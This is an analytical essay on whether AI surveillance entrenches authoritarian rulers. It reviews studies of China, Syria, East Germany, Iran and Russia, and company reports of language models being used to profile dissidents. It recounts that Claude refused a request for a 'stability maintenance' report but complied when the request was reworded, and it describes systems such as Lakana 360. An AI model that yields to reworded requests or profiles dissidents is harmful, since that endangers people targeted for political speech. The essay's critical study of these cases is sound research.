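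The Henan codes were false as health warnings but probably quite accurate as a guess at who might protest, since officials had picked people who could not access their savings. This was not a prediction error, and no choice of threshold would have prevented it. The case supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument about local officials' incentives, and it may well have taught people to distrust the codes, but it provides little evidence about calibration.

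They also treat the end of zero-Covid as an example of whiplash. In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns, many holding blank sheets of paper that had no forbidden words for censors to find. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid restrictions since the pandemic began.

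Lockdown policy explains these protests much better than prediction errors do. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* attributes them to frustration with zero-Covid. Even an error-free health code would have left people confined for long periods, because confinement was the policy. Wrong codes must have added to the anger, but it is hard to know by how much.

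The government also did not relax its treatment of dissent. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that it detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of what had happened while it was lifting the health restrictions. They also mention economic and administrative strain, which would have been a reason to change course even without protests. So the episode is good evidence that a government with extensive surveillance can face protests in many cities at once, but weak evidence that it alternates between flagging too many dissidents and too few.

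Xinjiang's police platform may be a closer match. Officials there went from confirming most flags to clearing nearly everyone within about a year. The official who described the change blamed the workload, not a public backlash, which fits the part of the theory about human checks becoming a bottleneck better than the part about whiplash.

### Whether fear needs accuracy

Surveillance can frighten people without being accurate. The reminder in Kazakhstan made people more cautious even though it was about the government's access to data, not the accuracy of any prediction. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* reaches the same results when people can only roughly estimate how much the authority sees.

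People's incentive to obey depends on whether obeying makes them safer. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that citizens learn from false positives that it doesn't. Their own example, a 99 per cent accurate search for ten threats among a million people, suggests that citizens would be slow to learn this. Nearly all the flags are wrong, but an obedient person has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged and an opponent has a 99 per cent chance, so obeying still lowers the risk by 98 percentage points.

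The incentive to obey disappears only when the system flags obedient people nearly as often as opponents. If obedient people had a 40 per cent chance of being flagged and opponents had a 50 per cent chance, obeying would lower the risk by only 10 percentage points, although people would be more frightened than before. Some people in Xinjiang were probably in that position, because they could not undo a relative's emigration or a trip they had taken in 2013, however loyal they were now. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument is strongest for people whom the state flags for things they cannot change.

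Fear also may not fade once people see mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make errors. People can ignore a forecast they distrust, but they can't ignore a police officer who acts on it. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* gives their view slightly more support. Its four experiments found more resistance to monitoring by an algorithm than by a person. The resistance included criticising the surveillance and working less hard, but none of the participants risked arrest.

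A bluff about surveillance deters only people who have heard it. Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing* describes authoritarian governments as largely concealing digital surveillance and censorship from the public and using propaganda to make them seem normal. If so, many people may be less afraid than the theory assumes, and their data less distorted. Advertising the surveillance would deter more people, but it would also make it harder for a ruler to learn what they think.

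### Whether behaviour can replace honest speech

A state that cannot trust what people post can look at their private messages, purchases and movements instead. Private messages only partly solve the problem, because people may know that someone is reading them. In September 2025 microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who joked about it in a private message to a colleague, using the word "immortality". The message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Someone who has had this happen is likely to be more careful in private messages too.

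People who move to safer channels do not necessarily give up politics. A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, which Festic and colleagues summarise, found that the national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and this fear led them to guard their privacy more closely and take part in politics more. Police who watched only public posts could have mistaken their caution for withdrawal from politics.

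People's movements and contacts are harder to fake than their opinions, because a petitioner who wants to reach Beijing has to travel there and organisers have to contact other people. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on protest in China, separates two uses of surveillance on these grounds. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves, while facial recognition lets the authorities identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. Stopping organisers this way does not require anyone to speak honestly. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) likewise found that China's automated censorship differs noticeably from human censors' decisions, and that its main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

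People can also adapt their behaviour, for example by leaving their phones at home. Xinjiang's platform treated a phone that had dropped off the network as a reason for an alert, but this was a poor signal of evasion because phones also break and run out of credit. Behavioural data generally show what someone did but not why, so a log of foreign calls would not show that the caller was a sister.

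Behavioural data are therefore a better substitute for speech in finding people who are organising than in measuring how many others agree with them. Most of those who joined the protests of November 2022 had probably shopped and travelled much like their neighbours until that month. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run confidential opinion polls and keep petition systems open because they still need to know what the public thinks, although poll respondents have the same reasons to be careful.

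## Whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

The main reason to expect surveillance to keep rulers in power is that a ruler who can find organisers may not need to know how many other people agree with those organisers. Surveillance could help rulers in four ways. Police can remove organisers before a movement forms. Fear of being identified can keep everyone else at home. Software can replace officers and informers who might disobey or change sides. Government contracts can create companies and databases that outlast the threat they were meant to address.

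The best evidence comes from China, where local governments acquired surveillance systems at different times, so researchers can compare counties with and without them. Because these thousands of counties share one national government, the studies measure protests, arrests and spending rather than whether rulers lose power.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. Local agencies bought more of the technology after unrest. About 18 extra events in a prefecture (one standard deviation) preceded a rise in purchases of roughly 0.7 contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations) in the next quarter.

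It is harder to find out whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because troubled places buy the most. The researchers used the weather to get around this. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder affect whether they also protest locally, and the police do not control thunder. In simplified form, the model was:

unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock)

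AI stock is the amount of AI that local security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and weather is how far conditions favoured unrest. Unrest, AI stock and weather are all measured in standard deviations. Where AI stock was average, weather one standard deviation more favourable raised unrest by 0.92 (β₂ = 0.92). Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less (β₃ = −0.23). Where agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of weather fell by more than half.

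Facial recognition bought by bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on protests. This makes it less likely that well-run places simply buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

The estimate for β₁ was only −0.008, so in average weather a larger stock of the technology made almost no difference to unrest. The technology seems to have reduced surges in unrest without lowering its usual level. Rulers may fear surges most, but the result does not mean that unrest fell by a quarter overall.

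The study concerns facial recognition, which identifies people. Economists often call it a prediction technology because it estimates whose face is in a picture, so the study is also easy to misread as evidence about forecasting behaviour. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people, and its description includes nothing about what they might do later. The data do not show how police used the systems. Police may have detained people they recognised, or people may have stayed at home for fear of being recognised. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, so seeing the equipment was probably not enough to deter it.

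Beraja and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that part of the Chinese state's power to coerce people comes from AI. They do not claim that China's stability is mainly due to AI.

### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) offers a theory of why surveillance would lead to more arrests. Rulers cannot easily tell radical opponents from moderate ones, because people hide their views. So they spend on welfare for everyone, which keeps moderates content and leaves radicals with few people to protest with. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, arresting them becomes cheaper than paying for welfare.

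Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system whose first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. Police in about 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, ahead of the rest. Spending on local police, prosecutors and courts then rose 11.6 per cent more in those prefectures than elsewhere. Using a second method, which allows for the possibility that places with heavy security spending got the system first, Xu estimates the difference at 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

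The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a US congressional commission's database, which draws on lists compiled by human rights groups. Pilot counties had about 0.095 more detentions a year than expected from the comparison, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. The increase is proportionally large but amounts to about one extra recorded detention per county every ten years, or about 63 a year across all the pilot counties. The true numbers are probably higher, since human rights groups cannot hear of every case.

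By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the others had closed. Xu suggests that police might already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for a ruler because organisers who had learned to hide would still be at work and harder to find, rather than in prison.

Welfare and farm spending also grew more slowly in places with the first-phase system. Xu estimates that the shortfall in social spending was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so a tight budget alone would not explain the shortfall. The evidence from the camera phase is less convincing. Pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected, but the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils hardly differed. Xu also counts smaller harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops as a sign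 of reduced government support, but faster urban growth in the pilot counties could also have shrunk harvests.

An increase in arrests does not show that police arrested the right people. Most of the detentions in Xu's data concerned association, speech or spreading information, which police can observe without forecasting anything. The system also identifies petitioners by looking them up on a blacklist. When someone on the list books a ticket to Beijing, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

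Early arrests can nonetheless destroy an opposition. Xu cites Sullivan's research on Guatemala, where police could break up organisers' groups by repeatedly targeting their clandestine work, while repression of open protest provoked more dissent. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of preventive repression. In the model, technology can help protesters as well as the state, but it may still strengthen authoritarian control. This result shows that the outcome is consistent with the model's assumptions, but not how often it happens.

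### Targeted and indiscriminate killing in Syria

Information can also change whom a government kills. Gohdes (2020) argues in *Repression Technology* that a government that leaves the internet on can use it to find particular opponents, especially in areas it does not fully control. Cutting the connection makes it harder for the opposition to organise but also deprives the government of information about its targets.

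Gohdes (2014) presented early results from Syria at a hacker conference. In provinces with full internet access, about one in four killings was targeted, compared with less than one in ten where there was no access. Gohdes's later book covers 2011 to 2015 and finds the same pattern, according to the author's summary in a CPH Tech Policy Brief (2024). Digital surveillance mattered less where the government had its own people on the ground.

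However, the government chose when to cut the connection, and often did so during military offensives. Shelling kills people indiscriminately whether or not they are online, so the offensives could explain some of the difference. A targeted killing may also be a mistake, because the term describes how the killers chose the victim, not whether they identified the right person.

Syrian forces detained people partly to obtain their Facebook and Twitter passwords, which would let them trace the detainees' contacts. This is closer to following links from a known suspect than to searching a whole population for future rebels. Such surveillance made violence more selective but did not replace it. It also did not keep Bashar al-Assad in power, and his government fell to an armed offensive in December 2024.

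### When wrong flags frighten people and when they anger them

A ruler may benefit even when the system flags the wrong people. Neighbours who see a harmless man taken away may not know he was harmless. If they do know, they may keep further away from politics. Even Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that governments gain what they call a "dictator's dividend" from fear of surveillance.

There is some evidence that surveillance helps rulers less over time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they regulate themselves and watch one another, but that this effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and revise their view of the risks. Following everyday rules is easier than giving up a serious grievance, so the effect on protest could be weaker still.

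Rulers have further reasons to worry about errors. According to Xu's review of the research, indiscriminate repression can lead to foreign sanctions, lower productivity, popular backlash and splits within the elite. Xu also cites a model by Siegel in which targeted repression prevents mobilisation better than random repression, particularly when repression is mild. A system with many false positives falls between targeted and random repression, because opponents are more likely than other people to be detained, but most detainees are not opponents.

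Whether arrests reduce or increase dissent can depend on small differences in how many people they frighten or anger. Suppose that an agency detains 1,000 people for each organiser it catches, and that each detainee has ten close friends and relatives. If anger turns one in 1,000 of those friends and relatives into an organiser, the agency has removed one organiser and created ten. But if the arrests also frighten 50 would-be organisers into giving up, the agency faces 41 fewer organisers than it otherwise would have. The numbers are invented, but they show why a high error rate alone is not enough to predict whether a policy will backfire.

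How much force the state can use against opponents probably matters more. In Xinjiang the state could also intern the detainees' angry relatives, and no uprising followed. A government with fewer police, or one whose officers have relatives among the detainees, would be taking a greater risk. Publicity matters too, and Xu suggests that rulers have a reason to publicise a few representative arrests and hide the rest, because this would deter people without revealing how many opponents there are. Hiding arrests would also make it harder for the families of wrongly detained people to find one another.

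Wrong flags therefore seem most dangerous to a ruler when many people share a grievance, know that others share it, and doubt that the state can punish them all. This judgement rests on scattered evidence, and none of the Chinese studies measures how many flags were wrong and compares how people reacted.

### Replacing officers and informers

Rulers depend on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and on informers, who may lie to settle a quarrel. A government that could replace these people with software would have fewer potential defectors.

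There are signs that surveillance technology replaces some security staff. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Gohdes notes that online surveillance reaches places where a government would otherwise need years to build up trusted local staff. Xu suggests that rulers who stop protests early will need the army less and so face a lower risk of a coup, but leaves this for future research.

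Rulers who hire fewer police may still depend on them just as much. In Xinjiang, the police platform produced alerts, but officials still had to go to people's homes. A smaller force may also give each remaining officer more power. An analyst with access to the whole database could do more damage by defecting than a constable could.

East Germany's surveillance relied heavily on informers. In the 1980s, about 1 per cent of the population secretly informed for the Ministry for State Security, the Stasi. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured the effects of this surveillance on society after the East German state ended.

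Researchers studying the Stasi compared counties on either side of district borders. A simple comparison of places with many and few informers could have been misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more people where it expected trouble. Central government made nearly all the other policies, but each Stasi district office ran surveillance in its own way, so neighbouring counties could have very different numbers of informers. To isolate the district's influence, the researchers predicted each county's density of informers from that of the other counties in its district.

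A one-standard-deviation increase in informers lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations, reduced monthly income by 84 euros, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in more heavily watched counties were less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote.

People who distrust strangers are presumably harder to organise, so these findings give some support to the idea that surveillance weakens opposition for a long time. But the Stasi still had its informers when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Lichter and colleagues compare counties under one government, so their study cannot show whether that government would have fallen sooner without informers. The government also protected itself by stopping people from leaving. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, and the outflow fell sharply only after the state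 built the Wall and ordered soldiers to shoot people who tried to cross.

Cameras and phone records may do less social damage than informers, because nobody has to betray a friend. If so, digital surveillance would harm trust and economic growth less, as Xu argues. It might also leave people with more of the trust they need to organise.

### Companies and records that outlast a crisis

Security contracts also help the companies that win them. Beraja and colleagues studied facial-recognition companies whose first police or security contract came from a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Within two years these companies had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some were for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, although the researchers found only 176 export deals among 7,837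 companies.

From these results and the effect on unrest, Beraja and colleagues infer a cycle in which repression funds innovation that then strengthens repression. They have good evidence for each half, but the full cycle remains an inference because they did not follow a new product from a company back to a police force and show that it reduced unrest further. Security contracts from calmer places also helped commercial software about as much as contracts from places with unrest, or slightly less. A company could therefore grow on police work unrelated to recent protests and still have reason to sell surveillance after protests ended.

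A government can also reuse records that were made for another purpose. In Venezuela, several million people signed petitions for a legal vote to remove President Hugo Chávez from office. Xu relates that the government identified the signatories in 2004 and distributed their names to officials in a simple program called Maisanta. Because people had signed their names, the program did not have to predict who opposed Chávez. Researchers later found that among voters listed as opponents, earnings fell by 5 per cent and employment by 1.3 percentage points.

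Sania and colleagues identify several design features that enable authoritarian practices, including the reuse of administrative data for political punishment, gaps in regulation, codes for ethnicity or other protected traits, and users who ignore the rules on human oversight. They found such features in democracies as well as autocracies. In their view, splitting responsibility among agencies and companies can be as dangerous as central control, because nobody has to answer for the whole system.

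Sania and colleagues make a strong case that entrenchment can begin with ordinary decisions about databases and contracts, well before anyone builds an accurate predictor, but they give no evidence about how long governments last. They chose all six systems from categories already associated with AI-enabled authoritarianism. Without a comparison group of systems that governments did not abuse, they cannot show how much difference each feature makes.

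### Russia and Iran

Russian police have used cameras successfully against very small protests. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone, and police detained him. He later won a case at the European Court of Human Rights. A lone protester is little threat to a government, but finding that person afterwards warns others that even a brief protest can have consequences. Some Russian activists have responded by wearing make-up designed to confuse the software.

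Glukhin had already protested, so the system did not have to predict anything. His case shows that police can trace a lone demonstrator, but not how many people stayed at home as a result.

Iran is a recent example of the limits of camera surveillance. After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. Many women continued to defy the code. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since 1979. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

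The different outcomes depend a lot on how many people protest. Suppose a police force can arrest 5,000 people a week. If 500 people protest and cameras identify them all, the police can detain them all within a day. If a million people protest, the same force would need almost four years, even with a perfect list of names. Identification therefore frightens people much less when they expect a large crowd than when they expect to be among the few who turn out.

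Iran also shows how a government can lose surveillance during a crisis. During mass protests in November 2019, the government shut down most internet access for about a week while security forces carried out mass repression. Gohdes concludes that the shutdown was meant to hide the violence and make witnesses censor themselves. The shutdown would also have cut off much of the online information police could have used to find particular people.

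Both sides of the debate can cite Iran's 2026 uprising. Anastasopoulos and Lian can point out that the cameras did not prevent it. Those who think technology entrenches rulers can answer that the government stayed in power, and that an uprising might have come sooner without the cameras. But the killing required large numbers of people willing to shoot, so on that evidence Iran's rulers still depended on human agents, even with the software.

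The uprising in Iran is a poor test of predictive surveillance because the street cameras were used to detect uncovered hair. Their failure to stop the revolt is not evidence that a system designed to find organisers would also have failed. Russia and Iran also differ in many ways besides their cameras, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the technology.

### Claims of permanent control

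*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) goes much further than the empirical studies. It lists "a stable unremovable totalitarian regime" among the existential risks from advanced AI, meaning those from which humanity could never recover. It classes authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic but generally recoverable. A permanent regime is a scenario about future AI systems, and the studies of China and Syria neither establish it nor rule it out.

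Anastasopoulos and Lian claim the opposite, that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". Their calibration dilemma is a good argument that errors will persist. But a ruler can make many errors and still remain in power, so control could last a very long time even without perfect prediction.

A government with a lower risk of losing power can still lose it. The table is based on the assumption that a government's chance of falling is the same every year.

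| Chance of falling each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Surveillance that cut a government's yearly risk of falling from 2 to 1 per cent would seriously entrench it. The government would be nearly three times as likely to last a century, although it would still probably fall before then. Ten years of observation would do little to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk, because most governments would survive the decade in either case.

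The evidence from China covers periods of about that length and concerns unrest and arrests. Rulers also fall to coups, wars and succession struggles, which street cameras may do little to prevent. Surveillance would also need lasting effects to keep rulers in power permanently, but in Xu's data the extra arrests had disappeared by 2017, and Chen and Zhan found that compliance weakened as people got used to being watched.

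## What language models change in the search for dissent

Most of the surveillance in those studies matched faces, names or phone numbers to a record. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also interpret text. Much of what states want to know about dissent is in posts, private messages, petitions, officers' notes and other text that, until recently, a person had to read.

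A keyword filter works only if someone has thought of the right words. With a language model, an analyst can ask whether a post criticises local officials and usually get a sensible answer, even if the post is sarcastic or in a language nobody in the office speaks. The model can also compare a person's social media accounts, travel bookings and police file, suggest which records belong together, and write a one-page summary. Security agencies have long done all of this by hand for a few people, and language models could make it affordable to do it for nearly everyone.

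### The cost of screening one person

Companies that run language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of screening with a language model. Someone building a surveillance platform, apparently for a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned details such as the authors' locations, demographic groups and political leanings.

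Suppose a person writes 1,000 posts and messages a year, averaging 50 tokens each. A model could process them in 40 batches of 25. Each batch would use about 2,000 tokens for the messages and instructions and about 1,000 for the model's answer, for a yearly total of about 120,000 tokens. Prices differ widely between models, so the table uses three assumed average prices for input and output tokens.

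| Assumed price per million tokens | One person | A million people | 25 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1.2 cents | $12,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 | 12 cents | $120,000 | $3 million |
| $10 | $1.20 | $1.2 million | $30 million |

A human reader who spent ten seconds on each item would need nearly three hours for each person monitored. It would take about 1,400 full-time staff a year to cover a million people.

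The table leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages and acting on the results. If the agency flagged 1 per cent of a million people, and an officer paid $10 an hour spent two hours checking each, the checks would cost $200,000, more than the reading costs at the middle price. When reading is this cheap, officers' time becomes the main expense, and the agency has a reason to have the model do the checking too.

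An agency can also run a free model on its own computers and pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes code for a Chinese social media monitoring tool that mostly relied on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta lets anyone download. Likewise, none of the surveillance cases Anthropic found involved its most powerful models.

### Systems in use

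Anthropic found the cases by investigating its own customers' accounts between January and July 2026. In Iran, it identified two units that it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units fed a shared case-management system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman holds their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has an "action" tab. One of the organisations claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

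In China, a city's cyber police used Claude to run a monitoring system that searched a government database and produced daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual on the method. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In a related case, a police academy student obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring their movements. Claude had refused an earlier request for a "stability maintenance" report but complied with a reworded one.

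The largest system was in Mali. A consultant who, according to Anthropic, was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can identify a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, infer secret meetings and flag people who use encryption, much as Xinjiang's platform flagged people for using a virtual private network. Officers can request a written dossier on any phone number, and the consultant removed the step that required a warrant. Other models running on local computers write the dossiers, so banning the consultant's Claude account did not stop the system.

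These are some of the best-documented cases, but they come from one company's records. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), researchers at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, draw all the examples in their commentary *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* from Anthropic's report. According to the news digest *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they caution that the report covers only what Anthropic could detect over a short period and does not prove that the surveillance led to physical attacks. Agencies that rely entirely on local models would not appear in the report, so the cases may over-represent less careful agencies.

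The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, produced *The party's AI* (2025) with support from the Human Rights Foundation (2025). The study reports that the Chinese Communist Party is using language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it develops. ASPI says this turns China's system of control into "a precision instrument". Anthropic's cases support the claim that Chinese agencies use language models routinely, but they don't include error rates to show how precise the results are.

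### Proposals and unverified claims

Many of the systems in OpenAI's threat reports may never have operated. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT only for help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of people's journeys. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a request to draft a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT returned about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data.

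The tool in Operation Peer Review was further along, since somebody was debugging its code. Its promotional material described it as a way to find online calls to attend human rights protests and pass them to the Chinese authorities. The operators claimed to have sent its findings to embassies, but OpenAI could not verify this.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on covert campaigns against critics. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and the use of AI, including locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, for monitoring and profiling. OpenAI found real posts that matched some of the harassment campaigns, which makes the user more credible in general. But it could not confirm the claims about the models, and an official writing a progress report has reason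 to exaggerate.

| System | What it was for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lakana 360, Mali | Intercepting communications and writing dossiers | Deployed |
| Iranian security units' tools | Identifying users and analysing opposition posts | In use |
| Chinese police and state security reporting | Daily briefings on critics and incidents | In use |
| S2T platform, Iran and the Gulf | Sorting users by location, group and politics | Pilot |
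| Chinese tool in Operation Peer Review | Finding calls to protest | Code written, use unverified |
| Uyghur travel warning model | Warning of people's journeys | Proposal |
| "Key persons" alert system | Collecting posts and sending risk alerts | Proposal |

### Catch and Revoke

The US State Department's AI-assisted review of student visa holders' posts is unusual because a trial made part of the process public. The review is part of "Catch and Revoke", which Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) described as an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described a task force that spanned several departments and whose full scope was unclear. EFF noted that reports of what the task force was looking for ranged from "pro-Hamas"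 sentiment to merely hostile conduct. Neither the AI tool's name nor an error rate appears to be public.

Two academic associations, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association, sued. The trial in July 2025 revealed much more about the part humans played in the operation, including that the government had looked into more than 5,000 people named on Canary Mission, a website that lists critics of Israel, according to Good Morning America.

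AAUP's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025) describes the procedure. A "Tiger Team" of intelligence analysts worked through the Canary Mission list and wrote reports on individuals. A second office reviewed each report and decided whether to send a letter to the State Department, which decided whether to revoke a visa or declare the person deportable. The plaintiffs argued that the analysts included unverified allegations, that the second office gave the reports only a cursory review, and that its letters made claims the reports did not support. They also argued that State Department officials confused support for Palestinians with support for terrorism. If the plaintiffs are right, people introduced serious errors at each stage without using a language model.

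In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the government had deliberately violated the First Amendment. In a passage quoted by the AAUP, he found that officials had intended "to target a few for speaking out" and so frighten others into silence. He issued an order on remedies in January 2026, and the Knight First Amendment Institute later published a notice of cross-appeal.

A second federal judge, Noël Wise, reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). Wise found that the policies violated the First and Fifth Amendments (Talk 1200, 2026, *Judge Rules Speech-Based Student Deportations Unconstitutional*). But a judge dismissed a challenge to the government's separate policy of checking visa applicants' social media, Inside Higher Ed reported. Trade unions have also sued over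 the surveillance of noncitizens, and their case was still in litigation when the Immigration Policy Tracking Project listed it in *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

The rulings against the government concern what it may punish and depend little on the accuracy of its software. A model that identified every pro-Palestinian post without error would still have helped officials violate the same rights, and more efficiently.

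### Which earlier limits weaken

Language models should reduce one common kind of false positive, the harmless post that contains a threatening keyword. Suppose a keyword filter picks out 1,000 posts that mention blowing something up, ten of which are real threats. If a language model clears 95 per cent of the harmless posts and keeps nine of the threats, about 59 posts remain and precision rises from 1 to 15 per cent. The model is a useful second test here because it uses the words around the keyword, which the filter ignored.

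Coded language is also less of an obstacle to a language model. In the earlier example of the mayor's 1,000 critics, a filter would find only the 100 who kept using the original phrase, while a model that recognised the pun could also find the 300 who had switched to it. The model would still miss the 500 who fell silent, and would probably mistake the 100 who posted praise for supporters. If the people using the pun realised that the police understood it, some of them would fall silent too.

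Automated reading could even weaken the feedback loop that comes from watching some places more than others. An agency that read every post in two towns would no longer learn more about one just because it had recruited more informers there. But Anthropic found that in nearly every case, state-aligned operators were pursuing communities their governments had long targeted. One Chinese reporting system began each run with an existing list of civil society outlets. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that AI was making surveillance cheaper more than it was changing whom governments target.

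Language models could also ease the staff shortage that led officials in Xinjiang to clear alerts with little checking. A model could gather the records behind each alert and draft a response in seconds. This would shorten the queue, but a draft based only on the agency's own files would be less likely to include the fact that the missing villager had been working in the fields.

Language models may leave the incentives of local officials largely unchanged. In the Chinese cases Anthropic described, local bureaus ran the models, partly to intercept petitioners before they could file complaints. A central government could, in principle, read complaints directly instead of relying on a county's version of events.

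### Reading opinions and predicting actions

Even a model that understood every text perfectly would not reveal what people intend to do. Suppose that 50,000 of a million people write angrily about the government, and that 500 people will join a protest next month, including 450 of the angry writers. A model that flags exactly the 50,000 angry writers has a precision of 100 per cent for anger but 0.9 per cent for protest. Whether someone joins may depend on a friend's invitation or the weather, which may not appear in the text the model reads. If the police detain all 50,000, they also cannot find out which 450 would have joined.

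The S2T platform asked the model for a confidence rating with each judgement, but this does not solve the problem. A rating of 90 per cent is useful only if about nine in ten judgements with that rating are correct, which is hard to check when a person has never declared their politics. Anthropic does not report that the operators checked this.

Tests of easier tasks are a poor guide to how well language models can predict dissent. Anthropic has developed evaluations of intelligence work, such as locating people from fragmentary information, and reports that models are making consistent progress. But testers can know a person's location in advance. To test predictions of protest or radicalisation, researchers would have to record the model's forecasts, leave the people alone and see what they did. Using a past protest would be quicker, but the training data of a more recent model may include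 news reports about it, so the model's answers might reproduce those reports instead of predicting who took part.

Comparing the model's answers with those of experienced analysts would also be quick, but it would mainly show whether the answers reflect the analysts' assumptions. Agencies can write those assumptions into the model's instructions. The Chinese religious affairs operation told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and apply the state's label of "evil cult" to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The state security bureau's reports treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. The Uyghur travel proposal did not define "high-risk". A model that applies such labels consistently may look accurate to the agency that chose them, just as a weak test can look precise when its target is defined more broadly.

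### When a summary becomes evidence

An officer may wonder where a score of 87 came from but be less likely to question a fluent paragraph with names, dates and a conclusion, because it looks more like the work of a colleague who has read the file. This could create another way for officers to treat a system's own output as evidence that its flags are correct.

Suppose a woman writes that she could kill her landlord, phones a cousin abroad every week and misses a community meeting. A language model summarises her file as "expresses violent intent, maintains regular foreign contact and avoids official activities". Each claim has some basis in the records, but the summary as a whole is badly misleading. An officer with 40 cases to finish approves it, and it goes into the woman's file under the officer's name. Three months later the model summarises the file again and adds that police have previously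 assessed her as violent. A second officer now sees two assessments that agree, although the second is based on the first.

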